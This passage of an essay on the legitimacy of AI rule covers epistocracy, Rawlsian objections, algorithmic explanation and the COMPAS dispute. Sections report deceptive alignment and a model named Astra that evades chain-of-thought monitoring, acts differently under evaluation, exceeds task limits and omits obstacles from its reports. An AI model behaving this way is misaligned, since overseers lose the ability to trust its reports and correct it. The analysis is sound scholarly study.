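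The third premise has two further problems, even if the expertise is real. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that an expert's orders help you only if it is easier to identify the expert than to work out the answer yourself. If citizens can't reliably identify the expert, they gain nothing by obeying. And if they have reason to pick different experts, none of those experts has authority over the whole country. With AI, one citizen might trust one company's model while her brother trusts a rival's. A public record of results could settle some of these disagreements. If the models judge whether claimants can wash without help, for example, visits from nurses can show which model is right more often. It is much harder to show which model is right about how to tax the rich for the benefit of the poor.

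The other problem, which Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raises in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, is that a better judge may have worse options. Suppose people pay their taxes fairly willingly under a parliament they elected. The parliament can choose among schemes that give labourers 26, 27 or 28, and it makes a small mistake and picks 27. Under an AI they didn't elect, people hide more of their income, so the best available scheme gives labourers 26. The AI reliably picks that scheme, and the labourers are worse off than they were under the parliament.

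*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that partly supports this. Participants earned money doing a tedious job and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default a random draw selected the recipient, but participants could pay for a system that gave them some influence over the choice. The more influence they had, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid the tax. However, most participants expected to find other people's choices of recipient acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people wanted influence largely so that they could send the money where they wanted it to go. An AI that reliably sent it there might therefore lose less compliance than in the example.

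### What a people does for itself

A common objection to epistocracy is that well-informed voters tend to be richer and better educated, so giving them more votes would increase the power of groups that already have plenty. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan argues that this objection is weak even against human epistocracy. The objection largely does not apply to an AI ruler, because no group of citizens gets extra votes, though the AI may still have learned some group's outlook in training.

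Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy all fail against AI rule. He proposes the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, which he thinks applies to every form of epistocracy: it would not give a people, as distinct from individuals, an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, a country that bans child labour after fifty years of strikes, sermons and lost votes can be proud of what it has done. If a machine had issued the same law, the children would have been just as safe, but the ban would not have been the country's own achievement. Its citizens could still be kind to one another in private, but they could no longer become a better people by governing themselves better.

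*The classical key to the AI revolution*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay on what modern democracies can learn from ancient ones, makes a similar point. Even if an AI could identify the judgments citizens ought to reach, it would leave out the process of deciding together, through which citizens exercise their agency and become accountable for the result.

An obvious objection is that people suffer while a society learns to correct its own injustices. Children worked in the mines while their country was improving itself, and nobody could have justified asking them to wait so that the eventual reform would be more meaningful. When an injustice is grave and an AI could end it now, a people's wish to end it by their own efforts looks self-indulgent. A defender of Donahue might say that democracies make fewer such mistakes as they learn. That is often true over a century, but it does little for the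 people who live at the start of it.

Another reply is that designing a just AI and agreeing to obey it would itself be a great achievement. But the generation that did it would leave later generations little opportunity to achieve anything similar. Later generations also inherit constitutions, but they can amend and argue about them, and sometimes they have to fight to keep them.

Donahue's objection is also much stronger against letting an AI make the law than against letting it process housing forms. No country takes pride in processing forms correctly, so a people loses little of the achievement Donahue wants to protect if an AI handles them while citizens and their representatives argue about who should have a right to housing.

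### The kind master

Republicans have a different worry, which doesn't depend on people wanting to achieve anything. For Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary republican, a person is free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere with her arbitrarily. A slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could start mistreating him at any time. On this view, even citizens whom an AI ruler treats well are free only if they can control it.

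*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this test to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate. When a human institution dominates people, republicans reform it by narrowing its powers or replacing its officials. Rost argues that if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, no such reform can remove it. A constitution may give people the power to override the system, but that power is of little use if they can't tell when to use it, or if the system can get around them.

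He compares the case with central banks, whose staff know far more about monetary policy than most voters do. Legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint another one. These checks don't all depend on each other, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee, and its governor can still lose the job. If a ruler were far more capable than its overseers, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge what the ruler is doing.

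An AI might accept limits voluntarily. Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost mentions that a capable AI might see the value of human trust and so welcome correction. But he attributes the success of the Roman arrangement partly to outside pressure. A dictator had a six-month term, and the people around him expected him to step down and could make him regret it if he didn't. An AI that gave up power only because it thought this best would be a very kind master, but citizens would still depend on it not changing its mind.

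A critic of republicanism could say that most of us already live under a power we can't check, because one voter among fifty million cannot restrain the rest. Republicans answer that she has an equal share in controlling the government, and that she can join with others to have more influence. Citizens have no such share when their ruler can't be controlled.

The objection has less force against less capable systems. Rost's argument is about machines that far exceed human abilities, while the AI in the example still makes a third as many mistakes as parliament. A competent official can still reread a home-care file and see that the machine overlooked a fall. This is awkward for supporters of AI rule, because each improvement in the machine strengthens their argument from results but also makes the machine harder for people to check.

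### How would anyone know?

The second premise is that the AI would meet the standard more reliably. Somebody has to establish this before the handoff, and it isn't clear how.

In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) argues that epistocrats can't identify competent rulers even among human beings. An exam can show what candidates know about economics or the constitution, but a competent ruler also needs to care about doing what is right, and a dishonest person can pass an ethics exam. Testing an AI poses the same problem. A model that gives excellent answers about the difference principle can state what the principle requires, but it may not act accordingly once it has power. Rost mentions the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while they are evaluating it and pursues other aims afterwards.

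Adelstein accepts that alignment has to come first. As evidence of it, he would look for good behaviour in important situations where the AI had a chance to misbehave, or for findings from interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Rost notes that current methods pick out individual features inside large models but don't explain the models' decisions. It is also unclear how people would recognise moral philosophy better than their own, since an argument too good for us to follow can look much like a bad one. That doubt came up when Adelstein discussed his essay on Forethought's podcast.

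Rost argues that anyone who defends a superintelligent ruler by its results faces a regress. To judge the results, citizens need measures of success, and they then need to know whether those measures capture what they care about. If the ruler understands society far better than they do, it may be the only one able to judge that. For example, if the AI reports that the least advantaged are 12% better off on an index it designed, an independent economist who can't follow the index can't confirm the claim. The regress is less troubling where people can check the outcome directly, such as by counting how many claimants ended up in hospital after the system refused them care.

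Even if an AI has no hidden aims, its makers' influence on its judgments is a problem. Engel tested four leading language models on variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to cause one death to prevent five. When this meant pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley, all four models were more willing to act than human participants were. When it meant pushing a man off a footbridge, or sacrificing one patient for five others, Claude was very reluctant and the other three were quite willing. Engel attributes such differences to the companies' training methods and safeguards, many of which they keep secret. A government that chose one of these models would also be choosing a position on when to sacrifice the few for the many.

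Adelstein suggests that an international project could build the AIs, or that governments could require leading models from several companies to agree before a plan went ahead. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to promote its own interests. But in Engel's lever case, the models agreed with one another and differed from people, so a panel of them would have confirmed their shared leaning. If the models disagree, whichever body makes the decision instead holds the power.

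The argument itself is also open to abuse. Brennan's blog post *Consequentialism, Democracy* discusses the worry that real politicians would use epistocratic language to justify excluding their enemies. A government that controlled the AI contract could do the same, and claiming that the system had found the other party's voters incompetent would sound more objective than the usual excuses. The risk of abuse doesn't make the argument false, but an instrumentalist has to count it among the results.

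Many people would feel safer if humans could veto an AI's decisions, but Adelstein thinks this would make things worse, just as it would be a mistake to let a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison leaves out how bad the worst mistakes are. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Human reviewers block half of the wrong ones, but also mistakenly block 5% of the 9,900 right ones. The veto then stops 50 errors and 495 good decisions, so it is worth having if the average error does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless block. That probably isn't the case in chess, but it could be in government, where one of the 50 errors might be the cancellation of an election.

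### The vote is one of the principles

A Rawlsian society has a further objection which, unlike the others, comes from the principles the AI is supposed to apply. The basic liberties include the right to vote and to hold public office. If an AI holds all political power, nobody can vote on who makes the laws or hold an office with political power. Because these liberties have lexical priority, no improvement in the incomes of the poor can make up for losing them, however reliably the AI delivers it.

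The argument for AI rule is therefore self-defeating in such a society. Its second premise is that the AI applies the principles more reliably than anyone else. But an AI that applied the first principle correctly would recognize that its own rule violated that principle and would call an election.

The principle requires that liberties be adequate as well as equal. A defender might point out that the citizens would still be equal, since none of them would have a vote, but that would not meet the requirement of adequacy. In the same way, a country that banned all religions would treat them equally without respecting freedom of conscience.

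Rawls's own writing provides a better defence. Since he allows limits on one basic liberty to protect the others, perhaps a society could give up the vote if the AI would protect free speech and fair trials much better than politicians do. In *A Theory of Justice*, he considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give extra votes to educated people. He compares the state to a ship, whose passengers let the captain steer because they believe he knows more than they do and wants just as much to arrive safely. Insofar as the comparison holds, Rawls says, extra votes for the wise might be perfectly just.

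This concession doesn't extend to rule by AI. Under Mill's proposal everyone still votes, and Rawls adds that people with less political liberty must be able to accept the arrangement. Unlike the captain, who will drown if he hits a rock, an AI that ruins a pension system won't lose a pension itself. Rawls also values self-government for more than its results, because he believes that taking part in politics develops people's intellectual and moral faculties and strengthens their sense of their own worth. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the related point that people who defer blindly to superintelligent systems lose a basis of their self-respect, the understanding that their own claims carry weight.

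Citizens might escape the objection by voting the AI into power. Adelstein discussed the idea of a "President Claude" on the podcast. Suppose the constitution lets an AI run for president, and it wins a four-year term against two human candidates. Everyone has voted and can vote differently next time. The losing candidates had the right to seek office, but voters preferred the AI. Courts and a human legislature continue to operate. This arrangement doesn't clearly breach the first principle, so a Rawlsian society could in theory accept it.

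Rule by an elected AI would no longer be epistocracy, though. The AI would have power because citizens chose it, even if they did so for its superior judgment. If they voted for a worse human candidate at the next election, the AI would lose power. Someone who accepts the third premise should find this intolerable, because it lets citizens remove a more reliable judge than themselves.

The escape works only if citizens can take the power back. A vote to hand it over permanently would not be valid. In his later work, Rawls treats the basic liberties as inalienable, so an agreement to give one up has no force even if people make it rationally and freely. Current voters also have no right to give away the votes of people not yet born. Adelstein himself would like an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention.

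Even a delegation that is legally reversible can become permanent in practice. Rost describes how this could happen without a coup. Legislators see the AI doing well in one area and sensibly give it another. Each step is democratic, though perhaps nobody would have voted for the combined result. In a crisis, the AI exceeds its mandate, the intervention works, and parliament approves it afterwards. The boundaries between areas are also vague, so there are soon good reasons for a system responsible for housing to make decisions about transport. After twenty years of this, the civil service might have nobody left who knew how to prepare a budget, and citizens could still vote the AI out, but only at great risk to themselves.

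The voters' judgment could also weaken. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* asks who would be qualified to resist a judgment that everyone considered superintelligent. Voters often dismiss human presidents, partly because they think they could have done better. If they stopped believing they could do better than the AI, its authorisation would become unconditional in practice, though still conditional in law. An incumbent AI that produced the country's statistics and briefed its newspapers would have further advantages.

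So revocable delegation avoids the objection as long as people can in fact revoke it, and an election every four years doesn't prove that they can. Better evidence would be the country sometimes voting the AI out, or taking back a department for a year, and managing tolerably well without it.

### Four societies

Societies with other principles would treat the same AI differently.

| Society | Could better results alone justify AI rule? | What would it require? |
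|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Higher expected well-being, counting the risk of permanent mistakes |
| Rawlsian | No | Citizens keep the vote and public office, and can really remove the AI |
| Libertarian | No | The AI takes no more from people than a human government may |
| Republican | No | Citizens can challenge and control the AI in practice |

A utilitarian should not always choose the AI, even if it would probably produce more well-being than parliament. Suppose parliament produces 100 units of well-being and the AI would produce 110, but there is a one in ten chance that the AI turns out badly, can't be removed and produces nothing. The AI's expected result is 0.9 × 110 = 99, so a utilitarian should keep parliament. If people could remove a bad AI quickly and recover half of the loss, the expected result would rise to 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 50 = 104, and the AI would be the better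 choice. Utilitarians therefore have a good reason to keep the vote as a way to remove a bad government, though they don't value it for its own sake.

Libertarians care more about how much a government does than about who runs it. Robert Nozick tells the story of a slave whose master gradually turns him over to ten thousand people, who vote on what he must do and finally let him vote too. Nozick asks when the man stopped being a slave. A libertarian who sees majority rule this way would not much regret losing the vote, and might welcome an AI that enforced contracts with fewer errors than the courts, especially if both parties had agreed to use it. The same libertarian would object to an AI that applied the difference principle perfectly, because it would still be taking people's property without the right to do so.

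Republicans might reject an AI president that had won a fair election but become too capable for anyone to oversee, even though Rawls's principle seems to permit such a president. But they don't insist that every official be elected, since judges in many republics are not. They could accept a modest, unelected system that decided home-care claims, provided the widow could challenge its decision on her claim before someone who could understand it and had the power to change it.

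## Do citizens need to understand the decisions?

If a council's AI system rejects a widow's claim for home care, she can hardly challenge the decision without knowing something about how the system reached it. Rawls thinks citizens are entitled to this knowledge even when they have no complaint about the result. His publicity condition requires that citizens be able to know and accept the principles and workings of the institutions they live under.

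### The publicity condition

A finance ministry might profess the difference principle but secretly set taxes by a utilitarian formula. A utilitarian might approve if the secrecy prevented unrest and total well-being rose. Rawls would object to the secrecy as well as the formula. Because the state enforces its rules by coercion, he wants the justification for its institutions to withstand public scrutiny. Institutions also shape people's characters and ambitions, and he thinks free citizens should be able to know about that influence and accept it.

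Gabriel (2022) extends the condition to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. Courts use risk scores when they decide on bail and parole, and agencies and lenders use similar systems to decide who gets welfare, housing and loans. Gabriel thinks principles of justice apply to these systems because they affect people's prospects so deeply. Some of the systems also change what they measure. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in which a lender who labels a borrower a risk and charges her more makes her more likely to default, whereas an engineer who studies a bridge doesn't change it.

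Gabriel therefore concludes that purely private goals, such as a contractor's profits, cannot justify such a system. Anyone defending one must offer a rationale that people with different beliefs could accept from a shared point of view. In his account, developers and the bodies that deploy their systems also have a duty to test these systems before use and explain their performance in non-technical terms, so that the public can debate the systems.

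This use of Rawls is easier than asking one program to carry out the difference principle, because citizens can examine how a single program works. But citizens could learn very little from an explanation of performance. If the council announced that its system had agreed with experienced nurses in 94% of test cases, the widow would know that the system was usually right, but not whether it was right about her.

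### Danaher's argument

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher argues that relying on systems people can't understand threatens legitimacy, even if the systems perform well. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. No machine has to seize power, and officials may still sign every decision. He models his argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts:

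1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

The first premise rests on the view that results and procedures both matter. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedures mattered, a respectful process would be legitimate even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

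Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. People usually shelve books with books so that anyone can find one. Amazon's software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, which is more efficient but puts unrelated products side by side. The workers know the purpose of the arrangement, but they need the software to plot a route to the items a customer ordered. Danaher fears that adopting useful systems one at a time could make public decisions similarly hard for people to follow without software.

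Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than a program's purpose. If a tax authority told them only that its program picks out likely evaders, that would not be enough for him, because people whom the state coerces must be able to scrutinise the factors the program relies on, though not every detail. He thinks this is hard to arrange because companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems produce rules that their own programmers can't always interpret, and each program runs on top of others, so understanding one may not explain the result.

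*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that Danaher's worry is no reason to despair, because many systems use simpler methods such as decision trees, which work through a series of questions that anyone can read. This is a good answer for a home-care scheme with a dozen questions, but it helps less with language models, which also change the problem. A language model will give as many reasons as anyone wants, in clear prose, but it is hard to know whether they are the real reasons for its decision.

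### Can people resist or adapt?

Danaher doubts that citizens should simply block such systems. They are everywhere, often unnoticed, and removing them would have drawbacks. An understaffed tax office that stopped using software would miss evasion, and public services would lose the money. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has suggested that automation protects minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that privileged people may dislike it for that reason. Danaher doesn't endorse this, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design might reduce bias.

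He is no more confident about adapting to them. Human reviewers can't check a system that nobody can interpret. If experts can interpret the system, citizens will depend on those experts, which brings back epistocracy. Even with drugs or implants that improved their reasoning, the most capable people could not follow billions of data points. Citizens who recorded officials with their own cameras would collect more evidence but would not understand the algorithms any better.

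Citizens could also have their own AI assistants. Danaher worries that people who wanted the full benefit of an assistant might learn to defer to it. In chess, the strongest human players weren't the best partners for a computer because they overruled it too often. He accepts that some combination of remedies could work, though he expects it to be difficult. For example, a law could limit governments to systems that experts can understand, and enhancements could bring everyone up to the experts' level.

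AI assistants are now common, so the widow can show a chatbot her refusal letter and ask which rule the council relied on and what evidence would support her appeal. This could help her a great deal, but the chatbot can't inspect the council's system, and if both run on the same model, they may make the same mistake.

Danaher's standard also seems too demanding in treating reliance on experts as a failure. Few citizens could check a drug regulator's statistics, and this alone doesn't make the regulator illegitimate. Danaher concedes that people already defer to experts, though he thinks we should overcome this if we can. A more modest version of his argument would treat incomprehensibility as a problem that gets worse as the system becomes more powerful and as it becomes harder to find anyone who can check it.

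### Whose duty is it to explain?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies. According to Volkov, opacity can undermine legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public, and algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards we use for human governments apply less strongly to such systems, and that anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs new grounds.

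The claim about opacity is plausible. When a fair lottery assigns a vacant flat, nobody can say why ticket 212 won instead of ticket 213. This wrongs no one, because nobody was entitled to such a reason, though the losers are entitled to evidence that the draw was fair. But a minister who closes a hospital owes the public an explanation, so she wrongs them if she hides her reasons.

The claim about algorithms is less convincing once we ask who deployed them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that the requirements of legitimacy apply to anyone whose decisions about designing, deploying or using a system substantially affect other people's interests. The requirements can therefore apply to several parties involved with the same system. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to assess defendants' risk. Its maker, Northpointe,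 gained an influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state.

On this account, the council still owes the widow an explanation after it buys the software, just as an employer whose payroll program breaks down still owes the wages. The employer couldn't excuse itself by saying that programs have no duty to pay anyone. If the council installs a system whose decisions it can't explain, it makes itself unable to do its duty, which is a wrong in itself.

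Volkov's argument is stronger if nobody is in charge. Suppose a system has governed a country for generations and everyone who installed it is dead. Anyone who could still change it or switch it off would arguably inherit the duty to explain it. If nobody could change it or switch it off, citizens would have no one to demand an explanation from, but they would also have lost control of their government, which matters more.

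### Authorising what you don't understand

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) gives another reason for wanting explanations. He imagines an AI called Landru that designs policies using data about the whole population's wishes. Its policies are so much better than the politicians' that citizens vote to adopt them automatically and do without politicians. Slater stipulates that well-informed citizens would have wanted these policies, but he thinks something is still missing because the citizens haven't authorised them. Similarly, an assistant who orders a new desk without permission wrongs her employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same one.

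Slater thinks the referendum on Landru doesn't solve this, because a people governs itself over time and so must authorise policies regularly. It must also know what it is authorising, because it is responsible for what it does and can't take responsibility for policies if it knows nothing about them or the reasons for them. Slater would let an AI draft laws if the public had a say on its proposals and could find out why the AI chose them over the alternatives. It is enough if some citizens can follow the explanation and will explain it to the rest.

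Voters already authorise much that they barely understand, and few read the manifesto of the party they vote for. Slater accepts that the information they need varies, and that choosing a general direction may sometimes be enough. His argument therefore rules out complete ignorance but does not settle how much knowledge is enough. It also concerns policies more than individual cases, so the public could authorise a home-care rule without learning why the system refused the widow.

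In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that authorisation, like consent, has to be informed. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. He can't show that he is a constable, and Lazar doubts that his order gives you any reason to obey. Authority depends partly on people being able to tell who has it. People also can't hold officials to account unless they can tell whether those officials are following the rules. Officials who use computers must therefore be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

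Lazar thinks officials owe this explanation mainly to the political community that gives them their power. They don't have to explain every decision unprompted, but they must be able to explain any decision when the community asks. This helps answer the objection that explanations teach people to cheat. A tax authority could explain its fraud checks privately to a committee of elected representatives, without revealing them to tax evaders.

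A common objection is that accuracy matters more than understanding. A patient would probably choose the drug that worked best, even if nobody knew why it worked. Lazar answers that doctors can test drugs in randomised trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust a doctor who wants them to recover. The council can't run a trial to find out what "safely" should mean, and it saves money each time it refuses a claim.

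But an explanation given only to a committee would be little use to the widow. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* points out that people who can't understand a decision can't meaningfully contest it, and that without their complaints a faulty system is less likely to be fixed. Some governments have nevertheless run automated welfare systems that gave claimants no usable reasons.

### The rule, the reason and the cause

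Much of this disagreement comes from people using "explanation" to mean different things. The widow might want to know the rule, the reason for the decision in her case, or what actually caused the system's output.

| What she might learn | In her case | What people can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The council gives care to people who need help to wash, dress or eat | Whether the rule is fair, and whether the council had authority to make it |
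| The reason in her case | A nurse recorded that she could do all three alone | Whether the record is true, and whether it justifies a refusal |
| The cause of the output | The system gave weight to her postcode | Whether the system is following the rule |

The reason given for a decision can be true, and enough to justify it, without being what caused it. Suppose 200 claimants can all wash, dress and eat without help, and half of them live in the north of the county and half in the south. The system refuses care to 90 of the northerners and 40 of the southerners. All 130 refusal letters give the same true reason, that the claimant can do these things without help. But 60 southerners get care, compared with 10 northerners, so something other than ability is affecting the decisions, and no claimant could discover this from her own letter.

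The council should therefore publish the rule to everyone in advance and give the widow the reason for the decision in her case. A technical account of what caused the decision may not help her much, but someone has to investigate such causes across many claims on the public's behalf. Lazar suggests changing a fact that should make no difference, such as a claimant's race, while keeping the relevant facts the same, to see whether the decision changes. He also wants to know whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a decision, because a system that is right by luck leaves people at risk.

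### Do a model's stated reasons match the causes?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may not show what caused the decision. One could test it by changing only the widow's postcode. If the decision changed and the chain of thought never mentioned the postcode, the stated reasons would be unfaithful, meaning that they didn't report what drove the answer.

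The latest evidence concerns a related property, monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. A monitorable model needn't be fully faithful, because it might leave out much of what influenced it and still write enough to expose misconduct. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company calling this a "substantial decrease".

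OpenAI gave Astra more than 13,000 tasks to see whether it could control its chain of thought. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, when this reasoning ran to several hundred words, Astra followed instructions to modify it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring. In some successful simulated attacks, it issued commands to other software without writing any reasoning.

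These results make a chain of thought poor evidence of what caused a decision. A council that didn't want its system to mention postcodes might only have to say so in the instructions. A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks and found that it often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning but exceeded them anyway. Clearer instructions about those limits made this much less common.

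The newer GPT-6.2 Astra seems to continue the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model is better at evading monitoring in some tests and more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. A caseworker who left out such obstacles might record that she had assessed a claimant without mentioning that nobody had answered the door. The tests don't show that Astra usually misstates its reasons. OpenAI says that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. None of these tests had Astra decide benefit claims and then compared its stated reasons with the actual causes of its decisions.

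Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information repeatedly through the same parts of the model. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

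### Officials can mislead too

Human officials don't always know why they made a decision. An official might refuse the widow because he is tired or she was rude to him, and then find a respectable reason in her file. In the war crimes experiment on federal judges, sympathy for the defendant affected decisions more than precedent did, but a judge would be unlikely to cite sympathy as the legal ground for her ruling. A rule that governments may use only decision-makers whose stated reasons always match the actual causes of their decisions would exclude people too.

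Lazar thinks this objection takes too gloomy a view of human reasoning. He adds that officials can explain a decision without analysing their private motives, by showing which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, who authorised them and whether they treated similar cases alike. He believes governments could meet the same demands when they use algorithms. This is a fair standard for both officials and algorithms, and it makes good records much more important than an eloquent chain of thought.

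One official's dislike of rude claimants affects only the files on his desk, while a similar quirk in a shared model affects every file in the country. But a model's quirks may be easier to find by experiment. In an afternoon, an auditor can have a model decide the widow's case a thousand times, changing her postcode or her manners, without relying on the model's own account of its reasons. The same test wouldn't work on an official, because he would remember the earlier versions. It works on a model only if the model treats the test files like real ones. OpenAI found examples of Astra reasoning about how its evaluators were assessing it and acting in ways that could undermine the assessment, so an auditor should mix the altered files with genuine claims.

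## Are decisions about liberty different from decisions about distribution?

For Rawls, decisions about liberty and decisions about distribution come under principles that work in different ways. Reversibility isn't the main difference, because mistakes of both kinds can be irreversible. A judge who wrongly jails a man for three weeks can't give him back that time. A council that wrongly refuses the widow's claim can reverse its decision and pay for the care she went without, but she may have fallen in the meantime.

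### Liberty as a limit

A society can partly achieve a distributive aim. If its tax system leaves labourers with 25 when a better one would have left them with 26, it has fallen short, and the next parliament can try to do better. A society can also weigh one person's loss against another's gain. On Rawls's view, it wrongs nobody if entrepreneurs get less than they might so that labourers get more.

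The basic liberties instead limit what a government may do to each person in pursuit of its aims. Suppose the police know that ten of the fifty men in a street will assault someone this year, but not which ten. Locking up all fifty would prevent ten assaults but also imprison forty harmless men. A government that saw liberty as one more good to maximise would weigh the assaults against the years of freedom lost, and would lock the men up if preventing the assaults mattered more. If liberty is a limit, the government may not decide this way, because each man can object that he has done nothing and that nobody has shown he will. Nozick calls such limits "side constraints".

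Rawls is less strict than Nozick, since he lets a society restrict a basic liberty to protect basic liberties. Assault violates one of these, the integrity of the person, so a Rawlsian can consider detaining someone to prevent an assault, but not to save the city money.

American courts draw a similar line. Katyal recounts that in a 1938 case about an economic regulation, the US Supreme Court said judges should generally trust the legislature on such matters, but suggested in a footnote that they should examine laws aimed at minorities much more closely. Under Ely's theory, which grew out of that footnote, judges should also step in when fundamental rights are at stake.

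Protecting liberty is still a matter of degree, because no society can do it perfectly. Every criminal court convicts some innocent people, and it could convict fewer if it spent more on each trial. So even a government that respects the limits liberty sets has to ask how often it jails people by mistake, and which people.

### Jailing people on a forecast

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In much of the United States, the judge can also set cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. No court has convicted him yet, so the judge can't justify jail as a punishment. The usual grounds for jail are that he might not return for trial or might commit a crime before it. Both are forecasts, and many courts use statistical scores to help make them.

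Rawls's priority rule limits which forecasts can justify jailing a defendant. Preventing violence protects other people's liberties, and making sure that defendants stand trial protects the rule of law. Jailing someone because he will probably be caught with drugs again is much harder to justify. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score used in dozens of American jurisdictions, at least keeps these risks apart. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of any new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn the ratings into a recommendation.

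A high risk of rearrest doesn't show that detention would help. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four types. "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested whatever the judge decided, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested either way. "Preventable" ones would be rearrested only if the judge released them without bail. "Backlash" cases would be rearrested only if she set cash bail, perhaps because a man who couldn't pay lost his job while in jail. Bail prevents a crime only in the preventable cases, but an ordinary risk score can't separate these from the hopeless ones, because it predicts only what happens after release.

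To compare ways of deciding, Imai and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to a crime after release and a loss between 0 and 1 to cash bail. The larger the loss assigned to bail, the better lenient decisions look. Someone has to choose that number. A utilitarian can count everything, including what a jail cell costs, while a Rawlsian may count only what threatens other people's basic liberties. This is another form of the problem of lexical priority and weights.

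### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that the COMPAS score was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended.

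Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why by relating four quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend. Precision is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend. The detection rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates high risk, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it rates high risk. For any group and any score,

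false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

Suppose the score has a precision and a detection rate of 0.8 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| High risk, would reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| High risk, would not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
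| Precision | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

If the judge jails everyone rated high risk, a harmless member of group A is four times as likely to go to jail as a harmless member of group B. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the score doesn't include anyone's group.

Chouldechova used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. Within two years, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. If precision and detection rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also detected a larger share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

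A judge could give harmless people in groups A and B the same risk of being jailed, but only by giving up something else. To lower group A's risk to 5% while keeping precision at 80%, she could jail only 125 of its members, 100 of whom would have reoffended. She would then release 400 future offenders from that group instead of 100. She could instead raise group B's risk to 20% by jailing another 120 harmless people, which would benefit nobody. A perfect forecast, which nobody has, would remove the conflict.

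### Which equality does equal liberty require?

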